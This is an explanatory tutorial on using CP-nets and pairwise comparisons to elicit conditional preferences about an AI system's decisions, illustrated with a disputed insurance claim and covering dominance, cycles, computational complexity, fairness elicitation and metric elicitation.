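# CP-nets and pairwise comparisons for eliciting conditional preferences about an AI system's decisions

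## Conditional preferences, CP-nets and pairwise comparisons: the basic ideas

A person has a conditional preference when their preference about one feature of a decision depends on the value of another feature. For example, a diner might want white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram with tables that records such preferences compactly. Computer scientists developed it at the end of the 1990s for programs that choose on a user's behalf, such as those that configure a product to a customer's taste. CP-nets can also be used for AI systems whose decisions affect other people, since those people often judge one feature of a decision differently depending on another. A designer can learn what they prefer through pairwise comparisons, in which they read descriptions of two possible decisions and say which is better.

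### The example: a disputed insurance claim

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle disputed claims. The system can settle a dispute itself or hand it to an employee. The reply letter can go out the same day or within a week, and it can give full or brief reasons.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Decider | P (a person) or S (the system) |
| Time | q (same day) or w (within a week) |
| Reasons | f (full) or b (brief) |

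One policyholder would rather have a person decide her claim than the system, because a person may notice what is unusual about her case and she can hold a person to account. If a person decides, she would rather wait a week than hear the same day, because a same-day answer from a busy claims handler suggests to her that he has not read the file. She also prefers brief reasons from a person, since she can ring him with questions and would rather he spent his time on the file than on the letter.

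If the system decides, both preferences reverse. She would rather not wait a week, because the system doesn't need the time and the wait would only delay her appeal. She also wants full reasons, because there is nobody to phone and she can check the decision only against the letter.

The policyholder is invented, but legislators have addressed the same features. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the growing use of AI to review health insurance claims in the United States, and several states have passed laws on it. In Colorado, insurers may use AI to speed up approvals, but a qualified human must make the final decision when the system recommends a denial, as the legislators behind the law explain in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*. Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer for denials, and a written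 explanation of the reasons and criteria, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Under both laws, who may decide depends on the outcome, because AI can approve a claim but a person must make the decision to deny one. The claims example omits the outcome to keep to three attributes.

### Whose preferences count, and why anyone asks

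A stakeholder is anyone whose preferences about the system's decisions are to count. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the word for all affected actors, often including the public at large, not just those with an economic interest. In this sense, the claims system's stakeholders include the claimant, the other policyholders whose premiums pay for the settlements, the employees who take over disputes, the doctors or garages waiting to be paid, and the insurer.

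Bachmann and colleagues want developers to consult the people affected by an AI system because a few people now make most of the consequential design choices, in which many others have legitimate and possibly conflicting interests. Most of those affected are not experts in machine learning, so the researchers expect that consulting them will typically require deliberation, or intermediaries such as advocacy organisations. This is a reason to ask about decisions, since questions about who decides a claim, how fast and with what reasons require less expertise than questions about training data or model architecture.

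*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a line of work in which developers elicit stakeholders' moral preferences so that an AI system's decisions reflect them. A system that assists one person can follow that person's preferences, but if it assists several people, somebody has to aggregate their preferences first. In both cases, errors in elicitation carry over into the system's decisions.

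Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking about individual decisions confuses means with ends. They instead asked participants about the overall results of a policy for allocating donor hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant, and used an optimisation program to find the decisions that would produce those results. Their objection has some force against the Time attribute, because the policyholder wants careful reading from a person, and a week is only her guess at how to get it. It has less force against Decider if she minds a machine's verdict in itself, as does the Colorado senator Lisa Cutter, who called it "inhumane" to leave such decisions to machine intelligence.

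### Attributes, outcomes and "all else equal"

An attribute is a feature of a decision that can take several values. An outcome is a complete decision, with one value for each attribute. The claims example has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. In the outcome (P, w, b), a person decides within a week and gives brief reasons.

People seldom state preferences between whole outcomes. They say things like "I'd rather have a person decide", and it takes care to work out which outcomes they are comparing. Philosophers studied this problem long before computer scientists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the subject to Sören Halldén's 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*, which added "better" and "equally as good as" to ordinary propositional logic, and to Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Von Wright proposed a principle he called amplification,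 under which preferring p to q means preferring p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r, where r is any circumstance the comparison does not mention. In other words, r must be the same on both sides.

This is usually called a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") preference. Sven Ove Hansson gave the best-known illustration in a 1996 article and repeated it in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001). While shopping for a living-room table, he told his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square one similar in height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

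On this reading, the policyholder's preference for a person means that they prefer (P, w, b) to (S, w, b), and (P, q, f) to (S, q, f). It implies no direct comparison between (P, w, b) and (S, q, f), because these outcomes also differ in Time and Reasons.

In an interview, it is easy to confuse preferences that hold "all else equal" with those that hold "all else normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. On the "equal" reading, this is no exception to his preference, because the two glasses differ in more than colour. On the "normal" reading, his preference covers only ordinary circumstances, which exclude poisoned wine. CP-nets use the "equal" reading, so a preference has to hold under every combination of the other attributes' values, including unusual ones. When someone says "I'd rather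 have a person decide", the interviewer therefore has to find out whether they mean always, with the rest held fixed, or just usually.

### Parents, preference tables and the network

Some of the policyholder's preferences hold whatever the other attributes are, and others do not. The formal notion behind the distinction is conditional preferential independence. Divide the attributes into three groups X, Y and Z, and write ⪰ for "at least as good as". X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z if, for every choice of values z, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂,

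x₁y₁z ⪰ x₂y₁z exactly when x₁y₂z ⪰ x₂y₂z.

In other words, once Z is fixed, changing Y never changes the order of X's values. Let X be Time, Y be Reasons and Z be Decider. When a person decides, the policyholder prefers (P, w, f) to (P, q, f) and (P, w, b) to (P, q, b). When the system decides, she prefers the same day whether the reasons are full or brief. Time is therefore independent of Reasons given Decider, but it is not independent of Decider, because changing P to S reverses her order.

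An attribute whose value can change the preference over another attribute's values is a parent of that other attribute. Decider is the parent of Time and of Reasons, and has no parent itself. A preference table lists, for one attribute, the preferred order of its values under each combination of its parents' values, with one row for each combination. A CP-net is a directed graph of the attributes, with an arrow from each parent to the attributes that depend on it, and a preference table for every attribute. The policyholder's graph looks like this:

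```
          Decider
          /     \
         v       v
      Time     Reasons
```

Her three preference tables have five rows between them. The sign ≻ means "is better than, all else equal".

| Attribute | Parent's value | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | (no parent) | P ≻ S |
| Time | Decider = P | w ≻ q |
| Time | Decider = S | q ≻ w |
| Reasons | Decider = P | b ≻ f |
| Reasons | Decider = S | f ≻ b |

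The row for Decider is the most demanding of the five. Decider has no parent, so she has to prefer P to S under all four combinations of Time and Reasons. One of the four comparisons is between (P, q, f) and (S, q, f). Here the person works in the way she likes least from a person, and the system works in the way she likes best from a system. If she would choose the system in this case, the row is wrong and the graph needs another arrow.

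An attribute can have several parents. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a man dressing for the evening. He prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. If the two match, he wants a red shirt, because a white one would make the outfit colourless. If they differ, he wants a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy. His preferred shirt colour depends on both the jacket and the trousers, so the shirt has two parents and its preference table has four rows.

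The arrows resemble those of a Bayesian network, the diagram that statisticians use for probabilities, but have a different meaning. The arrow from Decider to Time means only that the policyholder's preference about Time may change with the decider, not that people work more slowly than machines. The tables do not record how strongly she prefers one value to another.

Her network is also acyclic, meaning that no attribute depends on itself through a chain of parents. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of sensible networks with cycles in most domains, and confined most of their paper to acyclic ones. That paper expands a shorter conference paper, *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999), which introduced CP-nets. Other computer scientists had already built logics for "all else equal" statements. CP-nets were new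 in using the independence between attributes to store many such statements in little space.

### Why nobody can simply rank everything

With eight outcomes, a patient stakeholder could put the whole list in order and do without a network. But every additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of outcomes and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If there are N outcomes, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

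| Two-valued attributes | Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

With ten attributes, comparing every pair of the 1,024 outcomes at ten seconds a question would take about 60 days without sleep. A good sorting method would skip many pairs, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C presumably prefers A to C, but no method can guarantee a complete order with fewer than about 8,800 answers. The 1999 paper gives another reason against direct ranking, which is that each question is hard because the person has to keep two complete outcomes in mind and weigh all their differences at once.

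Preference tables stay small as long as each attribute has few parents. Ten two-valued attributes with at most two parents each need no more than 35 rows in total in an acyclic network. The tables become large if every attribute depends on all the others, since an attribute with nine two-valued parents needs 512 rows.

Any manageable method has to assume some structure of this kind. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a version of this for two people who always want more of each objective but whose preferences are otherwise unrestricted. Even finding the outcome with the highest total value for the two may require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume an additive score, which rates an outcome by summing separate points for each attribute's value (in their case, a weight times the amount achieved).

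An additive score is compact, but it cannot represent the policyholder's preferences, because it gives each value of Time the same points whoever decides. She prefers w to q when a person decides, so w would need more points than q. She prefers q to w when the system decides, so q would also need more points than w. This problem does not arise in the heart study, which assumes that an improvement on any objective never makes an outcome worse. A CP-net allows a preference to reverse, but it has no points and so does not measure how strong a preference is.

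### Pairwise comparisons and swap questions

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two outcomes is better. If the outcomes differ in only one attribute, the comparison is a swap question. An example of a swap question about Time is "A person decides your claim and gives brief reasons. Would you rather have the answer the same day or within a week?" The answer fills in a row of the Time table, if the graph is right.

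Suppose the designer asks instead whether she would rather have a person's decision within a week with brief reasons, or the system's decision the same day with full reasons. She may well find this easy to answer, but the designer cannot tell from her answer which of the three differences influenced her choice.

Of the 28 pairs in the claims example, 12 differ in one attribute and 16 in two or three. The five rows give the answers to all 12 swap questions, four in the Decider row and two in each of the others. Many of the remaining 16 comparisons follow from the rows through chains of changes to one attribute at a time, each for the worse, so the designer need not ask about them. Procedures for building a network determine which swap questions to ask and in what order.

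The main reason to ask for comparisons rather than numbers is that each row of a preference table holds an order, which is what a comparison supplies. Numbers are also hard to calibrate, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas the meaning of a comparison is clear.

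Experiments suggest that people also compare more reliably than they score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 workers per task. A random part of each group typed in a number for every item, while the rest saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors the same way. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17 percent, against 46 percent for typed numbers. The comparison groups were also faster in every task, probably partly because they gave only one answer for every two items.

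Five of those tasks had correct answers, which preferences do not have. The tasks closest to preferences were judging advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, where the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed. Comparison had a much smaller advantage there, with 29 percent disagreement against 31 for scoring on the taglines, and 22 against 27 on the search results. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also found an advantage for comparison, in a test with five experts judging paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion, and the gap was widest for overall quality. This suggests that comparison helps most where the criterion is vague, although agreement between judges does not show how accurately the method captures what each of them prefers.

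However, a comparison gives only one bit of information, far less than a score between 0 and 100. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and advise a small trial of both methods first. Goldberger and Rudi note that simple ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and quicker at separating good items from bad ones in a large pool. A designer with hundreds of finished outcomes to sift might begin with ratings. Five swap questions are enough to fill in the five rows of the policyholder's tables if she answers each one reliably and the designer already knows the graph.

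## What a CP-net implies about decisions nobody was asked about

The five rows of the policyholder's tables settle the swap questions and 14 of the 16 comparisons between outcomes that differ in two or three attributes. They also determine which of the eight outcomes is best. Some of the conclusions beyond the swap questions may surprise her, because she compared only decisions that differed in one attribute.

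### Finding the best outcome

We can find the best outcome by going through the attributes, parents before the attributes that depend on them, and giving each one the preferred value in the row that applies. Decider has no parent, and its only row puts P first. With P fixed, the Time table gives w and the Reasons table gives b. The best outcome is therefore (P, w, b), or Pwb for short.

Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep. They show that in an acyclic network without ties, it finds the one outcome that is better than all the others. To prove this, they start from any outcome and change its attributes one by one, parents first, to their preferred values. Starting from Sqf, the policyholder's tables lead to Pqf, then Pwf, then Pwb. Each change is an improvement with all else equal, and the process ends at Pwb wherever it begins, so Pwb is better than every other outcome.

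The sweep visits each attribute once and reads one row of its table, so its running time grows linearly with the number of attributes. With ten attributes, it reads ten rows instead of searching through every outcome.

The sweep still works if circumstances already fix some attributes. When no claims handler is available, Decider has to be S, and the sweep fills in q and f. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that displays medical records in this way. A physician's network might include a preference for a plain X-ray beside an enlarged part of a CT scan, and for an X-ray with its regions marked when the scan is hidden. When a reader enlarges part of the scan, the program treats that choice as fixed and works out the rest of the display again.

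Rules that exclude combinations of values are harder to handle. Suppose the insurer requires full reasons whenever a reply takes a week, which excludes Pwb and Swb. A sweep that sets Time before Reasons now ends at Pwf, and one that sets Reasons before Time ends at Pqb. No permitted outcome is better than either, and the network does not rank one above the other. Finding the best of the permitted outcomes therefore requires comparing the candidates with each other, which is harder than a sweep.

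### Worsening flips and dominance

A CP-net compares whole outcomes using worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one attribute to a value that its preference table ranks lower, with all else fixed. Changing w to q in Pwf is a worsening flip because the Time table ranks q below w when a person decides. The same change in Swf is an improvement.

The induced preference graph has a node for every outcome and an arrow for every worsening flip. The policyholder's graph has 12 arrows, one for each swap question. The diagram shows nine of them, all pointing down the page. It omits the arrows from Pwb to Swb, from Pwf to Swf and from Pqb to Sqb, since longer routes already connect each of those pairs.

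```
            Pwb
           /   \
        Pwf     Pqb
           \   /
            Pqf
             |
            Sqf
           /   \
        Swf     Sqb
           \   /
            Swb
```

One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Here is a chain with four steps, Pwf ≻ Pqf ≻ Sqf ≻ Sqb ≻ Swb:

| Step | Change | Row behind it |
|---|---|---|
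| Pwf ≻ Pqf | a week becomes the same day | Time, when Decider = P: w ≻ q |
| Pqf ≻ Sqf | a person becomes the system | Decider: P ≻ S |
| Sqf ≻ Sqb | full reasons become brief | Reasons, when Decider = S: f ≻ b |
| Sqb ≻ Swb | the same day becomes a week | Time, when Decider = S: q ≻ w |

Time changes from w to q at the start of the chain and back to w at the end. Both changes are for the worse because the decider changes in between, which reverses the preference about time. The chain also shows that Pwf dominates Sqb, although these two outcomes differ in every attribute and no swap question compares them.

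The argument assumes that her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Under that assumption, Boutilier and colleagues prove that an acyclic network implies a preference between two outcomes exactly when a chain connects them. If a chain leads from one outcome to another, every complete ranking that fits the tables puts them in that order. If no chain connects them in either direction, some of these rankings put one first and some put the other first.

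Many papers trace the same chains from worse to better and call each step an improving flip. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2017) also draws the arrows of the preference graph from worse to better, so a reader should check the direction before interpreting a published diagram.

### Why parents take priority over children

In the diagram, all four outcomes in which a person decides are above all four in which the system decides. Even Pqf, the worst of the first four, is better than Sqf, the best of the other four. Yet she said only that she would rather have a person decide than the system, all else equal, not that Decider mattered most.

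The priority comes from combining that row with Time preferences that reverse when the decider changes. Considering Decider and Time alone, an outcome has a fault in an attribute if its value for that attribute is not the one preferred in the row that applies. Pq has a fault in Time, because she wants a person to take a week. Changing P to S gives Sq, which has a fault in Decider but none in Time, because she wants the system to answer the same day. Sq is worse than Pq by her Decider row, so the fault in Decider is worse than the fault in Time. The four outcomes are therefore in a complete order, Pw ≻ Pq ≻ Sq ≻ Sw.

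If she preferred w to q whoever decided, Sq would have faults in both attributes and Sw only in Decider. The tables would then not rank Pq against Sw, because Pq has a fault in Time, Sw has one in Decider, and no single change swaps one fault for the other.

Boutilier and colleagues themselves found the priority of parents somewhat surprising. It has limits, which they show with a longer version of the dinner example. The diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. He wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, so as not to eat two fish courses, and he wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Compare these two dinners:

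| Main course | Soup | Wine | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Vegetable | Red | Main course |
| Meat | Vegetable | White | Soup and wine |

The network does not rank them. Changing the main course of the meat dinner to fish removes the fault in the soup, but the wine, which depends on the soup, is still wrong. In the claims example, Time and Reasons both depend directly on Decider, so changing the decider can remove both faults at once. A fault in Decider is therefore worse than faults in Time and Reasons together.

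If the policyholder prefers P to S under all four combinations of Time and Reasons, and her preferences are transitive, the priority in this result follows from her preferences. The risk is that a designer who assumes that Decider has no parent might ask about only one combination, such as whether she prefers Pwb to Swb, and fill in the row from her answer.

An outcome in which a person decides can be paired with one in which the system decides in 16 ways. Nine of these rankings depend on the arrow from Pqf to Sqf, which represents a comparison she never made. The other seven follow from the remaining arrows. Before relying on the network, the designer should therefore ask her, "Would you rather have a same-day answer with full reasons from a person or from the system?"

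The same arrow matters when some outcomes are impossible. Suppose claims handlers cannot write full reasons on the same day, so Pqf never occurs. Whether Pwb is still better than Sqf depends on whether a chain may pass through an impossible outcome. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes both conventions. If chains may pass through Pqf, Pwb is the only best outcome. If they may not, Sqf is also undominated, because a single worsening flip led to it only from Pqf. A designer has to choose a convention and state it. Allowing the chain seems closer to what a stakeholder means by a preference, provided she can make sense of a question about a decision that cannot happen.

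### Incomparable outcomes

The policyholder's network ranks 26 of the 28 pairs. The two exceptions, Pwf with Pqb and Swf with Sqb, are incomparable, meaning that the CP-net ranks neither outcome above the other. In Pwf, a person takes the week the policyholder wants but gives fuller reasons than she wants. In Pqb, a person gives the brief reasons she wants but answers too soon. The tables do not show which fault bothers her more.

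Two outcomes that the CP-net leaves incomparable are not necessarily equally good to her. She may firmly prefer Pwf to Pqb, or the reverse, and the designer can find out by asking. Exactly four complete rankings of the eight outcomes fit her tables, because two pairs are incomparable and each can be ordered either way.

In this example, simpler preferences would leave more pairs unranked. Suppose she preferred a person, a week and brief reasons, each regardless of the others. Three rows would express this, but they would rank only 19 of the 28 pairs, and 48 complete rankings would fit them. They would not rank Pqb against Swb, for example, because she gives up the week in the first and the person in the second. The large number of ranked pairs in her actual network therefore reflects the strong priority of Decider and is not evidence that the elicitation went well.

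Sometimes a designer should leave outcomes incomparable on purpose. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) uses a CP-net to represent a man's judgements about whether someone may jump a queue. One variable records whether the queue is at an airport. He doesn't choose the location, and the network expresses no preference between its values. It therefore doesn't rank outcomes at an airport against outcomes elsewhere. An insurer could treat the size of a claim in the same way. If the table for size ranked small claims above large ones, the network might unintentionally imply that any handling of a small claim is better than any handling of a large one.

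Recording the values as equally good would not solve this problem. Boutilier and colleagues show that such a tie can make a network contradictory. Suppose the policyholder called P and S equally good, all else equal, but kept her two preferences about Time. Then Pw would be better than Pq, Pq as good as Sq, Sq better than Sw, and Sw as good as Pw, so Pw would have to be better than itself. A designer should declare two values of a parent equally good only if the preferences that depend on that parent are the same under both values.

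### Cycles

Everything above assumes an acyclic network. If Decider depends on Time while Time depends on Decider, no attribute comes first, so a forward sweep cannot start. The consequences depend on the rows of the preference tables. The two cases below leave out Reasons and keep the policyholder's Time table, in which w is better when a person decides and q is better when the system does.

Suppose she wants the decider and the timing to suit each other, so she prefers P if the answer takes a week and S if it comes the same day. Pw and Sq are then both better than Pq and Sw. Both are locally best, meaning that no change to a single attribute improves them. Neither dominates the other, so the tables are consistent but don't determine which of the two she prefers.

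Now suppose she prefers P if the answer comes the same day and S if it takes a week. The rows imply

Pw ≻ Pq ≻ Sq ≻ Sw ≻ Pw.

The chain returns to its starting point, so Pw dominates itself and no ranking satisfies the network. Each table is valid on its own, with one clear order in every row. Goldsmith and colleagues use a network of this form to show that checking the tables one at a time cannot establish that they are consistent together, so someone has to follow the chains. Contradictory answers can produce such a network, as can a designer who fills in rows by assumption.

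Cycles among attributes can also appear when a designer corrects a row. Suppose the policyholder, asked about same-day answers with full reasons, prefers Sqf to Pqf and keeps her other answers. Her preference about the decider now depends on both Time and Reasons, which depend on Decider. Her preferences among the outcomes don't form a circle, but Pwb and Sqf are now both locally best, and the network ranks only 18 pairs instead of 26. It also no longer implies that she prefers every decision by a person to every decision by the system.

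Researchers disagree about how far CP-nets should accommodate cycles. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a cycle makes all its attributes equally important, which they think is rare. They also suggest merging the attributes that form a cycle. Decider and Time would become one attribute with the values Pw, Pq, Sq and Sw, and the policyholder would rank these four directly. They acknowledge that merging takes more space. Her Reasons table, for example, would grow from two rows to four.

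Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic networks cannot express some ordinary preferences. For example, a diner may want red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also want meat with red wine and fish with white. No acyclic network over the two attributes implies exactly these preferences. Because this example is as ordinary as those that motivate acyclic networks, a cycle among the attributes is a reason to check the chains but is not by itself a sign of error.

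A claimant's answers can still be useful when they create a circle among outcomes. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a set of preferences without any circle from one in which at least one outcome is undominated. Suppose a claimant says she prefers a week when a person decides, but the same day when a person decides and gives full reasons. These statements contradict each other when the reasons are full, because Pwf and Pqf each dominate the other. They do not conflict when the reasons are brief, and they do not make any outcome better than Pwb, so a designer could still offer Pwb while asking her to clarify the rest.

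### Two ways to compare outcomes

A dominance query tests whether the network implies that one outcome is better than another. An ordering query tests only whether some ranking that fits the tables puts one outcome before the other. The policyholder's network implies that Pwf is better than Sqb, so only that order is possible. Both orders are possible for Pwf and Pqb, so neither outcome dominates.

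Boutilier and colleagues give a fast method for finding a permissible order in an acyclic network. It compares two outcomes on each attribute where they differ but agree on all of that attribute's ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). If one outcome has the better value in all of these attributes, it may come first. Pwf has a better value than Sqb in Decider, which has no ancestors, so Pwf may come first. Pwf and Pqb agree on Decider, but Pwf has the better value in Time and Pqb has the better value in Reasons, so either may come first.

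The method takes linear time for a pair of outcomes and always finds at least one permissible order, but it can miss the other when both are permissible. For the two dinners above, it compares only the main courses and finds that the meat dinner may come first. It misses that the fish dinner may also come first.

A program can sort a list of outcomes by applying the method to every pair, so that no outcome comes before one that dominates it. This order is good enough for showing a customer products with the likely favourites near the top, but it doesn't establish that a stakeholder would prefer each item to the next, because neighbours may be incomparable. Someone who wants to show that a claims system chose a worse decision than it could have made needs a dominance query.

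### How hard the reasoning is

Dominance queries are harder because a program may have to search for a chain of flips, and a flip that looks promising can make the target outcome unreachable. For example, a chain of worsening flips from Pwf to Sqb has to start by changing w to q. Changing P to S first gives Swf, from which the only worsening flip leads to Swb, the worst outcome.

The computation needed to work out what a CP-net implies depends on the network's shape. In a tree, such as the policyholder's network, no attribute has more than one parent and there are no cycles. The table compares trees of two-valued attributes with broader classes of network, using results from Boutilier et al., Domshlak et al., and Goldsmith et al.

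| Task | Tree, two values per attribute | Any acyclic network | Networks that may have cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a best outcome | linear time | linear time | NP-hard |
| Check that some ranking fits the tables | always true | always true | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether one outcome dominates another | quadratic time | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete |

Quadratic time means that doubling the number of attributes multiplies the work by about four. For an NP-hard problem, no known method keeps the work from growing explosively in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but researchers believe they are even harder in general.

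Dominance can be decided in polynomial time even when attributes have several parents, provided that the number of parents is limited, each attribute has two values, and the graph has no loops even when the direction of its arrows is ignored. The evening clothes example, in which the shirt depends on the jacket and the trousers, meets these conditions. The problem becomes NP-complete in a slightly wider class of graphs, which may contain such loops but have at most one directed path between any two attributes. Boutilier and colleagues left open whether the problem is harder than NP for acyclic networks with many paths between attributes.

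These results describe how the worst cases grow, but when a network is built from interviews, the stakeholder's time will usually limit the number of attributes before computing time does. Ten two-valued attributes produce a preference graph with 1,024 outcomes and 5,120 arrows, which a computer can search almost at once. Twenty produce about a million outcomes and ten million arrows, which an ordinary laptop can still search. Thirty produce more than a billion outcomes, and searching the whole graph becomes impractical for routine use.

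In larger networks, a program can save work by ruling out parts of the search. Laing and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds up penalties for faults, with a parent's penalty large enough to outweigh its children's. In the claims example, penalties of 1 for a fault in Time, 1 for Reasons and 3 for Decider would work. Pwb then has a total of 0, Pqf has 2, Sqf has 3 and Swb has 5. Every worsening flip raises the total, so an outcome can never dominate one with a lower total, and the program can abandon any chain whose total passes the target's. The numbers only aid the search. The 3 comes from the shape of the graph, and Pwf and Pqb both score 1 although the policyholder may strongly prefer one of them.

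Laing and colleagues propose a different score for the same purpose. They tested it on 100 random acyclic networks for each combination of network size and maximum number of values, with ten dominance queries per network. It was more effective than either of the two existing methods they compared it with. But the results of such tests depend on how the networks are generated. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, warn that the usual ad hoc methods may have introduced a large statistical bias into earlier experiments, and provide a way to sample networks uniformly. Even an unbiased sample of all possible networks may not resemble the networks people produce when they describe their preferences.

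Another shortcut is to stop the search at a fixed length. According to Laing and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found by experiment that in fairly small networks of two-valued attributes, the longest chain needed to answer a query has about (n + 1)²/4 flips, where n is the number of attributes. For ten attributes, that is about 30 flips. Nobody had proved the formula in general, and it fails for attributes with more than two values. Boutilier and colleagues cite a result that chains can grow exponentially if attributes may have any number of parents, so the formula cannot hold for all large networks. A program that stops at this length may therefore wrongly report two outcomes as incomparable.

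The quadratic method for trees also fails when attributes have many values. If the Time attribute listed every wait from one to thirty days, a program would have many more intermediate changes to consider. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, show that the running time stays the same as for two values under two conditions. The person must always prefer either more or less of the attribute, and preferences about other attributes may change at only one point on its scale. A claimant would meet both conditions if she wanted the system to answer as soon as possible and a person to take as long as possible, and if her wish for full reasons depended only on whether the wait exceeded a week. She would fail the first condition if she wanted a person to take about a week.

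## Choosing the attributes and deciding whether a CP-net suits them

Before questioning stakeholders, a designer has to decide what they will compare, which attributes and values will describe it, and what kind of model to build from their answers. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later. For example, if the designer doesn't specify in the questions who makes the decision, the policyholder will sometimes picture a person and sometimes the system, and her answers about Time will seem to contradict each other.

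### Comparing decisions or people

The swap questions in the claims example compare two ways of handling one claim. Stakeholders can also compare two people whom a system treats differently, or two complete systems that make different mistakes.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask about pairs of people, because they think most of us cannot define fairness but can recognise unfair treatment in a particular case. They show a stakeholder two individuals, A and B, and offer four answers:

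- The system must treat A and B the same way.
- A must do at least as well as B.
- B must do at least as well as A.
- The system may treat them differently without any constraint.

A does "at least as well" as B if A's probability of a favourable decision is at least as high as B's. Suppose a stakeholder says that A must do at least as well as B, but the system would approve B's claim with a probability of 80 percent and A's with 50 percent. This violates her constraint by 30 percentage points. A program searches for the most accurate classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes, here "pay" and "refuse") that keeps such violations small. The designer sets two tolerances. The first is a buffer subtracted from each pair's violation, so a buffer of 10 points would reduce the 30 to 20. The second caps the average of what remains, weighting each constraint by the share of stakeholders who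 asked for it.

Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 people and COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The participants differed greatly in what they considered fair and in how much their constraints conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict.

This method captures how one claimant's treatment should relate to another's, which a CP-net for a single claim cannot do. But it covers only relative treatment, so a system that refuses every claim satisfies every constraint. The learning program therefore has to favour correct decisions. The researchers illustrate the difference between equal and correct treatment with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone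 else.

### Comparing whole classifiers

Metric elicitation asks a person to compare classifiers by their errors. An insurer's classifier, for example, can reject a valid claim or approve an invalid one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find a person's preferred trade-off with few questions.

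In the simplest version, the person rates a classifier by

score = a × TP + b × TN,

where TP is the share of all claims that are valid and paid, TN is the share that are invalid and refused, and a and b are unknown weights. If a claim is valid with probability p, paying it adds a × p to the expected score and refusing it adds b × (1 − p). The best classifier therefore pays whenever p is at least b/(a + b). Each trade-off between a and b has its own best threshold, so a search for the right trade-off can proceed by comparing thresholds.

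Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the researchers set a = cos θ and b = sin θ and search for the angle θ between 0° and 90°. The search begins with five evenly spaced angles:

| θ | Pay if p is at least | Badness of refusing a valid claim, relative to paying an invalid one |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | only wrongful refusals matter |
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 2.4 times as bad |
| 45° | 0.50 | equally bad |
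| 67.5° | 0.71 | 0.4 times as bad |
| 90° | 1 | only wrongful payments matter |

The insurer works out the errors each of the five classifiers would make and asks the person to compare each classifier with the next, which takes four questions. Her rating rises to a single peak as θ increases and then falls. If she prefers the 22.5° classifier to both its neighbours, the peak must lie between 0° and 45°, so the program discards the other half of the range. It then takes the classifiers at 0°, 11.25°, 22.5°, 33.75° and 45° and asks four more questions. Seven rounds, or 28 questions, narrow the range to 0.7°. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision, and the researchers prove that no method can achieve a slower rate of growth.

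The efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The person must care only about how many errors of each kind occur, not about who suffers them or whether anyone can explain them. Her rating must have the assumed form, and the insurer needs good estimates of p. She may answer wrongly only when two classifiers are almost equally good by her own standard. The error that these wrong answers can cause grows with the square root of the largest gap she cannot reliably judge, so halving the error would require reducing that gap to a quarter of its size.

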